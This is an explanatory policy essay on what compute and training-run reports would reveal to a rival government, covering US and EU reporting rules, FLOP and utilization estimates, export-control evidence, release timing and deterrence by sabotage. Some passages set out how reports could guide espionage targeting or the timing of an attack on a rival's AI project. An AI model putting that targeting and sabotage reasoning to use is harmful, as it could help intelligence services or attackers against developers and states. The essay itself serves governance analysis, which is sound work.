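# What training-run reports would tell a rival government

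## What a training-run report contains and who would see it

In a training-run report, a company that operates data centers tells a public authority about a large AI computation on its machines. Governments began to propose such reports in 2023, partly because computing is one of the few inputs to an advanced AI model that outsiders can measure. Researchers have also studied how states might declare their AI computing to one another, so that each could check whether the others were keeping an agreed rule. The same facts could also help a rival government. If it learns how much computing a foreign developer uses, when and for whom, it may plan its own AI program better or choose better targets for its spies.

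Developers train an AI model by feeding it very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind, whether it produces a new model or trains an existing one further. The US Commerce Department has used a wider definition, "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which would include even a brief adjustment to a finished model.

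Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute means either the number of operations in a run or the chips that perform them. A reporting threshold is the amount of compute above which someone must report a run, and the usual American figure is 10^26 operations. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than three thousand years to do that many, so developers link tens of thousands of chips together.

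A compute provider is a company that runs AI computations in data centers it operates, for itself or for customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts both cloud companies that rent out machines and firms such as Meta, which mostly supply their own staff. If the definition left out firms that supply themselves, a developer could escape a rule by classing its training as internal work.

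### The possible fields

A full report could give the customer's name, the type and number of chips, the data center's location, the start and end dates, the total number of operations and the purpose of the run. Providers already hold much of this information because they bill customers and can see basic technical data on how they use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably use such data to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model for its users) and estimate the compute it consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not see what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, so it would have to rely largely on the customer to state the run's purpose.

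### What governments have asked for

The nearest real counterpart to a provider's report is in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. The rule would have required American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. It left the exact threshold for later. A company would have had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning of it.

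Half of the proposed form covers the customer's name, ultimate owner and address, where the training request came from, the means of payment (including the card or account number), and the internet addresses used for each login, with dates and times. The other half covers the run's estimated number of operations, expected start and completion dates, and chip model, as well as the security of trained weights, including any breach in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. The bureau did not ask for the number of chips or the site, although it could have asked the provider further questions afterwards. An American developer renting from an American cloud company would not have appeared in these reports.

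The bureau addressed that gap in a second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) in September. Any American company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the bureau each quarter. So would anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast enough links between its machines. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about training plans, who possessed the weights, security measures and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The executive order behind the proposal also called for reports of each large cluster's location and total computing power. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it described the information as "extremely sensitive".

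AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, still listed the September proposal as unfinalized that November. The bureau had completed neither proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which also ended the instruction to collect these reports. Both texts still record what an American administration thought worth knowing. The bureau did collect some information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it believed were developing, or planning to develop, models of this class.

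Since August 2025, Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after they know that it will. The developer files the notice, not the compute provider, and the count covers all of a model's training rather than a single run. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the compute and training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

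The 2026 bills in Congress are mostly about danger and only indirectly about computing. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, normally at least every three months. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill covers models above 10^26 operations but would not require developers to give chip counts, run dates or sites. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists this version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised it.

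Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals as of December 4: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE draft comes closest to needing training-run reports. It would let a Commerce Department center set limits for developers on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing is the obvious input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without figures much like the ones the bureau wanted in 2024.

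| Field | Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2024 | Federal Register, September 2024 | EU AI Act | U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Foreign customer, in detail | Developer or cluster owner | Developer | Developer |
| Chip type | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Number of chips | No | Computing power of each cluster | Not listed | No |
| Location | No | Location of each cluster | Not listed | No |
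| Dates | Expected start and end | Plans for the next six months | Training time, on request | No |
| Total operations | Estimate | Whether above 10^26 | Evidence of passing 10^25; total on request | Only as a condition of coverage |
| Purpose | No | Not listed | Intended tasks, on request | Intended use, published at release |

### Owning computing and using it

The September 2024 proposal combined reports on the computing clusters a company owns with reports on the training runs it carries out. Information about clusters changes slowly, and some of it is visible anyway, since a large data center is hard to hide from a satellite. Reports on training runs are much more sensitive because they can reveal what a photograph of the building doesn't show, such as which customer the chips are serving this month or when the job will end.

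In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide an inspector's work in a related way. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second check means accounting for all the activity of known data centers and looking for hidden ones. Ownership declarations help with the second check because an inspector needs a list of chips before asking whether all of their time is accounted for.

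Checking declared uses can require much more information than a training-run report contains. If states have agreed on a rule about what a model may be able to do, inspectors must identify the models, data and code that a developer used and then test them. A declaration for that purpose could include the weights and source code. Anyone who stole those would have the model itself, so Baker and colleagues prefer that developers make such declarations through technology that keeps the contents confidential. A basic training-run report includes a customer's name and two dates but no weights or code, so the same concern doesn't apply to it.

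### How a report could reach a rival

The most open route is direct exchange, in which two governments agree to give each other the same kinds of report. The rival then reads every field but cannot be sure the entries are true, because a state that knows who will read its report has a reason to slant it.

States could instead send their reports to a joint international body, which would examine them and share only its findings. How much the rival learned would depend on the body's confidentiality rules and on what the rival's nationals on the staff passed to their government.

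Reports might also travel through a partner government. A country that shares its reports with an ally depends on the ally to keep them secure and to be discreet with others. The number of readers can also grow at home. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to restrict the confidential reports to officials with a specific need to know, but it would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive them. Under the January 2024 cloud proposal, foreign companies would have held the details before the US government did. Those that resell American computing would have compiled reports on their own customers and sent them to the American provider, which would have had 30 days from the transaction to file them with the government.

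A rival government could get reports through theft or a leak without any agreement between states, so even reports collected for domestic reasons would be a target for foreign spies. The Defense Production Act would have covered companies' answers under the September 2024 proposal. It forbids officials to disclose such information unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defense, but that ban would not stop an intruder. Companies would have sent their quarterly notices to the bureau by email, and in 2023 hackers whom Microsoft traced to China got into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

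A stolen report may also be more believable than an exchanged one, because the company wrote it for its own regulator rather than for the rival, and often under threat of punishment. The January 2024 proposal, for example, provided for up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

### Intelligence value

A report is useful to a rival only if the rival decides something better because of it. Intelligence value, in this sense, is the improvement in a rival's decisions beyond what it could have managed with the knowledge it already had. Decision theorists express the same idea as a difference:

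*value of a report = expected result of the best choice with the report − expected result of the best choice without it*

Both results are judged by the rival's own aims. Suppose a ministry will pay for a second large data center if its competitor has more than 50,000 chips at a certain site. If satellite photographs already put the number between 80,000 and 120,000, a report of exactly 100,000 does not change the decision, even if the figure was secret. If the photographs allow anything from 30,000 to 120,000, the same report could persuade the ministry to pay. A false report that the rival believes can have negative value, because it may lead the rival to a worse choice than it would have made without the report.

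The reports could most obviously affect how many chips a rival government decides to buy or subsidize, and how soon. They could also affect its export controls. An American official reading a Chinese report would look first at the type of chip, to see whether restricted hardware had reached a Chinese data center, and might tighten the rules if it had.

An intelligence service that knew the customer and the site could narrow down whom to recruit and which network to attack. The answers to the security questions in the January 2024 proposal might be more useful to it than the number of operations, because they would describe how a developer stores its weights and where its defenses had failed before. A government that knows which training runs the other side has under way can also estimate how much a proposed limit would hurt that side, and bargain accordingly.

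Information that helps a rival does not always harm the reporting country. A government that wrongly suspects a crash program abroad might spend less on its own program once it sees the true figures, which could make both countries safer. Intelligence value measures only how much the rival's decisions improve, so harm to the reporting country must be judged separately.

### A sample report

Suppose that a compute provider files the following report with its own government. The report is invented, and it has four fields:

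- **Chips:** 100,000, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second
- **Duration:** 90 days
- **Customer:** one, named
- **Site:** one data center

The number of chips and the site go beyond what the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted from cloud companies in January 2024. The sample contains no payment details, security information or stated purpose. It also omits the total number of operations in the run, which a reader would have to estimate from the other fields.

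## What reports reveal about the scale of computing

To estimate the total operations in the sample run, a reader can use the formula that Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI computing, sets out:

*operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds*

A chip's peak speed is the highest number of operations per second that its manufacturer lists. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so utilization in large runs is typically 30–50%.

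In the sample, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second could together perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilization the run would use about 3.1 × 10^26, three times the usual American reporting threshold. A rival would not know the 40%, but could use the typical range of utilization to estimate a total between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26, so leaving the total off the form hides little.

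### Working backwards to utilization

If the provider did state the total, a reader could turn the formula round:

*utilization = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × seconds)*

The sample run took 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 2,160 hours). Utilization would be 50% if the stated total were 3.9 × 10^26 operations, and 30% if it were 2.3 × 10^26. The difference matters commercially because a developer at 50% needs only 60,000 chips for a job that takes 100,000 at 30%.

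Much of that gap comes from engineering skill, such as arranging the work so that chips keep calculating while data moves between them. A rival whose engineers manage 35% would learn from a figure of 50% that large savings are possible, but not how to achieve them. A low figure is harder to interpret because it may result from poor software, slow links between chips, or a week of repairs between the start and end dates.

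A form that asks for both total computation and chip-hours reveals more than a form that asks for only one of them. The January 2024 cloud proposal did not ask for the number of chips, so a reader could not have worked out utilization from that form alone.

### Model size and training data

A second rule connects operations to the model itself:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split training text into. Training a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

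For the sample, the rule gives only the product of parameters and tokens, which is about 5.2 × 10^25. If the developer used 20 tokens for each parameter, the model has about 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. If it used 400, the model has about 360 billion parameters and was trained on 144 trillion tokens. A rival would need some other clue, such as the speed or price of the finished model, to choose between these possibilities.

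Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, and the rule applies only to the parameters active for that token. The total number of parameters could be many times larger without changing the number of operations much. The rule also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model generates large amounts of text during training, and generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter.

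### A test on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about one model to check both formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining, the main training stage, used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out at 54 days.

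The second rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To calculate utilization, a reader also needs the chip's peak speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the hardware, describes the H800 as similar to the better-known H100, but with slower links between chips and lower speed in a high-precision format that language models hardly need. A reader can therefore use the H100's peak speed for the calculation.

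NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists peak speeds of 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both figures are for calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so its peak speeds are half as high.

| Peak speed used | Most operations possible in 2.664 million chip-hours | Implied utilization |
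|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 9.9 × 10^14 a second | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 8-bit, 2.0 × 10^15 a second | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% |

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and the rest at higher precision, so neither row is exactly right. Both are also slightly low, because the rule of six leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one another. The same run can look normal or very inefficient depending on which number format is assumed, so a rival that did not know the format could misjudge a developer's skill by a factor of two. This ambiguity is probably common, since Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

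The first formula gives a close estimate even without DeepSeek's token count. A reader who knew only the chip-hours and the chip type, and assumed the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would have estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about 16% too many. Using all 671 billion parameters in the second formula would give 6 × 10^25, six times what the chips could have done at full 16-bit speed. A rival with the chip-hours could therefore have deduced that only part of the model was active at a time, even if DeepSeek had kept that secret.

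DeepSeek's training run was too small to report under the main thresholds, at about a thirtieth of the American one and a third of the European one. The company's chip-hour count excludes its earlier research and trial runs. A government that relied on threshold reports would have missed both the model and the experiments behind it.

### What a year of reports adds up to

Suppose the provider files three reports like the sample in one year, for consecutive runs at the same site. The site's chips then spent 270 of 365 days, or 74% of the year, on large training runs. The rest of the time, they were running smaller experiments, serving users, under repair or idle.

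A rival that adds up the reports from all sites can tell that the country has at least as many chips as were in reported runs at the busiest moment. To find the share of national capacity that goes to training, the rival also needs the total number of chips, which must come from ownership declarations or outside estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes almost the same calculation, called "compute accounting," in which data centers keep a registry of what their chips do and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A rival with access to that registry could see how many chips the country might switch to training in an emergency.

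Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing and where its bottlenecks lie. If a country owned a million chips but never reported a run on more than 20,000, a monitor could infer that the bottleneck was probably the power supply, the links between machines or the software, rather than a shortage of chips. In China's case, Epoch AI identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the main limit on Huawei's output. An American analyst could partly check that judgment by counting the Huawei chips in reported runs each year.

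The reports would still cover only part of a developer's computing, so a rival that took the reported runs for the whole would badly underestimate the developer's effort. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and split its computing that year about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the sample's peak speed is a 16-bit figure, its 100,000 chips are each about as fast as an H100, and the run would use less than 6% of OpenAI's total.

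### Chip types as evidence of export-control breaches

An American official could check the chip types in a Chinese report against the export controls, which have banned different chips at different times. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip available to Chinese firms, gives the dates. Nvidia's A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022. Its replacements for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, were legal until October 2023, and the weaker H20 until April 2025.

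An H800 in a Chinese data center does not prove smuggling, because Chinese customers lawfully bought about 116,000 of them. A large cluster of B200s there would be strong evidence of it, since the B200 is a newer and much faster chip under American restrictions. The official would need to know the site as well as the chip type, because a Chinese company can generally rent the same B200s in Malaysia without breaking American rules, though neither field would identify the smuggler.

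Evidence from these reports would replace much of the guesswork about how many chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up court cases and press investigations and finds allegations covering the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of the actual amount smuggled is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have uncovered between 10% and 80% of it.

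A Chinese provider that expected American readers would have an obvious reason to list B200s as H800s, but the formula makes that lie harder to sustain. A B200's peak speed is about 2.5 times an H800's, so a run that used 40% of its B200s' peak would appear to use 100% of the peak of the same number of H800s, which no real run achieves. The provider would also have to falsify the total or the number of chips, or leave the run out. A stolen report might list the chips accurately, since selling them is not illegal in China.

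Reports that listed chip types would also settle some public arguments. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information on the hardware behind at least 40% of top models. Among notable developers, only Zhipu had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports have often linked DeepSeek to them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, American export controls are holding back Chinese training less than their supporters hope. A report that also gave the number of operations would show how well the domestic chips performed, which ChinaTalk regards as an open question.

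### What outsiders can already estimate

A rival can already learn much about large data centers without any reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify a site's cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the power the computers draw. They infer the chip type from what the owner is known to have bought, then divide the power by the amount each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Company statements and building permits, which often list backup generators, provide further checks.

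Epoch AI's error analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts for its computers, so satellite analysts would usually estimate between 71,000 and 140,000 chips if they had the chip type right. The chip count in the sample report would narrow that range to a single number.

The method can also fail. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated a power capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment to count. Even if researchers could estimate the number of chips perfectly, they often would not know who uses them.

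As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

Analysts can still learn a fair amount about a single Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The researchers inferred that buildings were operating partly from the blur of turning fans and, at one building, from cars parked outside. To estimate the number of chips, they relied on a reported occupancy of about 76% for equipment racks in the area. They could not see whether the chips were training models. If all the chips worked on one run at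 40% of peak performance, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 36 days.

A foreign intelligence service presumably makes more accurate estimates than these public ones, because it has its own satellites and agents and can buy commercial analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research company SemiAnalysis sells a data-center model that relies partly on satellite images. A report would therefore probably add less to what the service knows than the width of the public ranges suggests.

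### Where a report would narrow the range most

The table compares public estimates of computing capacity, in millions of H100-equivalents. The company figures are for December 2025. The last column shows the top of each range divided by the bottom.

| Whose computing | Source | Central estimate | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Epoch AI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Epoch AI | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
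| Anthropic | Epoch AI | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Epoch AI | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | Epoch AI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |
| China, all sources | ChinaTalk | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 | 2.7 |
| China, legal imports | ChinaTalk | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | 1.4 |
| China, domestic chips | ChinaTalk | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | 2.0 |
| China, rented remotely | ChinaTalk | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 | 3.0 |
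| China, smuggled | ChinaTalk | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 | 7.0 |

The United States would learn more from reports about China's national computing capacity than China would learn about America's. Outsiders know about as much about China's total as about Meta's laboratory, but the uncertainty about China amounts to 3 million H100-equivalents, more than the central estimate for any American developer. Most of that uncertainty comes from smuggled chips and chips rented remotely.

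Reports exchanged between the two governments might not cover smuggled or rented chips. China would be reluctant to list the smuggled ones, and many of the rented ones are in Southeast Asia, where the operators would file with some other government or with none. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. It favors requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as the January 2024 proposal would have done. Washington could require that of American companies without Beijing's agreement.

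The share of Chinese computing that goes to training is even less certain. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates China's total computing from what Chinese firms need to train and run their models. It assumes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the minimum need to 558,000. It also assumes that China uses only 20% of its chips at any time, which raises the total to 2.8 million. That total matches the count of chips, but this is weak support because assuming 40% would have halved the total. Training-run reports would replace the assumed cluster size with a measured one.

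China would gain most from American reports on individual runs. American companies' total computing is fairly well known, but the leading ones publish much less about each model than DeepSeek did. When Epoch AI has to guess a model's training time and hardware, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, it allows for its estimate of the computing used to be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. When it knows the chips and dates and has to assume only utilization, it allows for a factor of 3. Two of the sample report's four fields, the number of chips and the duration, would be enough to narrow the error that much.

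## What reports reveal about timing

The sample report gives the length of the run but not its start date. With that date, a rival could estimate when the developer will have a new model. How much a rival could learn also depends on when the report arrives, since an authority can ask for it before, during or after the run.

### Before, during and after a run

The American proposal of September 2024 covered runs planned within six months, so officials could have learned of a run up to six months before it began. The European notice also works largely as an advance report. At 40% utilization, the sample run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in under three days, and its developer would know that before starting.

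Planned training dates can slip for reasons the dates don't reveal. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the American developer Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January. A rival that saw only the dates might have suspected a technical failure. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted a "higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

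A live report confirms that a run is in progress. If a provider had to report a run when it passed 10^26 operations, it would report the sample run on day 29, with two-thirds of the work still to do. If the provider also had to update the report, a reader could see stoppages and judge whether the run was on schedule.

After the run ends, the provider can give actual dates instead of expected ones. By then the developer has the model, so the rival has lost most of its warning time.

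### Estimating a release date

If the 90-day sample run starts on January 1, 2027, it ends on March 31. A rival forecasting the release must then add the time the developer needs for further training, testing and preparation, and there is little public evidence on how long that takes.

In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". The memo leaked, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong model" internally* describes it.

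*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted list by miclchen, shows when outside testers got access to models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. The evaluation group METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, and Apollo Research, another tester, received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch in February 2026. These dates only roughly indicate when training ended, because developers sometimes give testers a model that they are still training.

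If the gap is between three weeks and seven months, the sample developer would release its model between April 21 and October 31, 2027. The recent cases make spring more likely than autumn, but they are too few to support a percentage. If the run was the last stage of training rather than pretraining, the release could come even sooner.

A rival that knew the start date but not the length would have a much wider window for the release date. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. If those are the limits, the release could come between mid-March 2027 and the end of April 2028. Knowing the planned length therefore cuts the window from more than thirteen months to about six.

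The table shows how much notice a rival would get if the release came on April 21, the earliest date in the narrower window.

| When the authority receives the report | Date for the sample run | Share of the run still to come | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the start | July 1, 2026 | All | 42 weeks |
| At the start | January 1, 2027 | All | 16 weeks |
| On passing 10^26 operations | January 29, 2027 | Two-thirds | 12 weeks |
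| Two weeks after the end | April 14, 2027 | None | 1 week |

The developer might also use the model internally long before selling access to it, or never release it. According to Rojas, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. The end of training may therefore matter more to a rival government than the launch. Anthropic has said it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days. If the sample developer followed the same rule, a rival could expect that research to speed up from mid-April, whether or not the model had launched.

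Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead". Notice at the start of the sample run would give a rival sixteen weeks, about half the average gap. A Chinese ministry could not close the gap just by knowing the date, but it could bring forward a subsidy or advise a developer to start its own run sooner.

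### Pauses, failures and mobilization

A series of reports shows how often a developer trains. If the sample developer began 90-day runs on January 1, May 1 and September 1, a rival would see pauses of about a month between them and could reasonably expect another run to begin around New Year. The rival could make the same forecast from reports filed only after each run ended, so even late reports can give some advance notice of the next run.

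The series might also show failures. Suppose a run planned for 90 days stops after 20, and another of the same size starts at the same site a week later. The developer may have abandoned the first attempt and begun again. Or it may have repaired a fault and continued from a saved copy of the model, which would count as a second run if the form treats each continuous computation separately. A rival would need the form's rules, and probably several more cases, to tell a developer in trouble from one making routine repairs.

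Reports that leave out individual runs may still reveal timing. Daley warns that a sequence of aggregate attestations (certified statements about total activity) may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He adds that records of chip availability and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is.

For example, suppose the sample run began on January 16 and the data center reported only how many chip-hours it spent on large runs each month. The totals for February and March would each match 100,000 chips running all month. January's total would be 38.4 million chip-hours, or 16 days of work for the same chips. A reader could work out the exact start date from this if the site had only one large run and no long stoppages. Several overlapping runs would make the calculation much harder.

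A sudden cluster of reported runs across a country would show how fast the country can mobilize its computing. If reported runs used 200,000 chips in May and 700,000 in June, a rival would know that the country could start training on another 500,000 chips within about a month. The rival would not know whether the government had ordered the increase, because several companies might have received new chips at the same time or happened to finish their preparations in the same month.

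### Warning and exposure

The dates that expose a developer's schedule also make the reports useful as a warning. A rival could learn that a large run was about to begin from a report that left out the customer, the chip type and the site, but not from one that left out the date or gave it only after a long delay.

Daley examines this bargain using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on covered chips, and undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

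Both states could keep developing AI under this agreement, with less risk of surprise. If Washington trusted the system and saw no Chinese declaration, it could assume that no new large run was about to start and might avoid an expensive emergency program. If it saw one, it would have until the end of the run to ask questions or prepare. Daley argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

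The bargain is plausible only if both states expect to keep developing AI, doubt that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and value warning more than concealment. If a large lead could give lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to declare its runs. Daley also expects states to restrict their data because they fear what a rival might infer from it. That would leave more doubt about compliance.

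No agreement exists to give notice of planned training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, but reporting incidents is different from giving notice of planned runs.

### Threats to disrupt a rival's project

A live report that includes the site could reassure a cautious state, but a hostile one would learn where an important run was taking place and how long it had left. The potential loss from an interruption grows as the run uses more computing. By day 80, the sample run would have used 192 million chip-hours, although a developer that could resume from a saved copy would lose much less than that.

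Some strategists think this kind of vulnerability could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states may deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that saw a rival close to gaining such control would fear for its survival and try to disrupt the project. If every major power expected that response, none would gain by trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

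The threat of sabotage works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's activity and be able to sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise identifies an assumption that outsiders can monitor progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

Timing is especially important if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a rival would then have to attack before the project was complete. A fearful government that knew the expected completion date could judge how long it could wait. That might discourage a hasty decision, but the date could also become a deadline for an attack.

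AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments are likely to misjudge one another's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might wrongly fear a breakthrough. They might also miss a new model design that needed little hardware, or learn of rapid progress too late to respond. The article's example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than leading American models.

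Training-run reports would address only part of this objection. They could prevent a false alarm by showing that the stockpiled chips were not being used for large training runs. They would be much less useful against a developer like DeepSeek, whose V3 training run was well below the main reporting thresholds. The dates and chip count of a declared run also would not show how capable the finished model would be.

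AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage anyway, because a rival with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. This incentive is a reason to expect threats, but it doesn't help governments judge when a project is dangerous.

Even reports that calm a rival can therefore do harm. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that long uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger, which favors openness. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that openness may reduce suspicion while making an attack easier. He adds that China's leaders might not want to attack, and might instead let American developers lead, collect the results through espionage and try to put the technology to use faster.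 A live report would still help them, mainly by showing when there was something new to collect.

### What is already public

Companies already disclose some of their timing. Any government could read in Amodei's essay that Anthropic planned to start its next pretraining run in January, and that the date might slip again. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, which gives investors a reason to press it for such dates. But Rojas notes that the company gave no launch date, and the announcement left out the run's exact start date, length and site, which a full report could contain.

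Frequent launches don't necessarily mean frequent large training runs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more models on November 9. An outsider can't tell from those dates which models came from new large runs and which came from further training of an older model.

Decisions about staff and products can also help a rival estimate timing. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security, which suggests a slower pace. The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. Daley lists hiring, publications and power consumption among the clues an analyst could combine with official data. Power use alone is ambiguous, because a data center also needs a lot of electricity to serve users.

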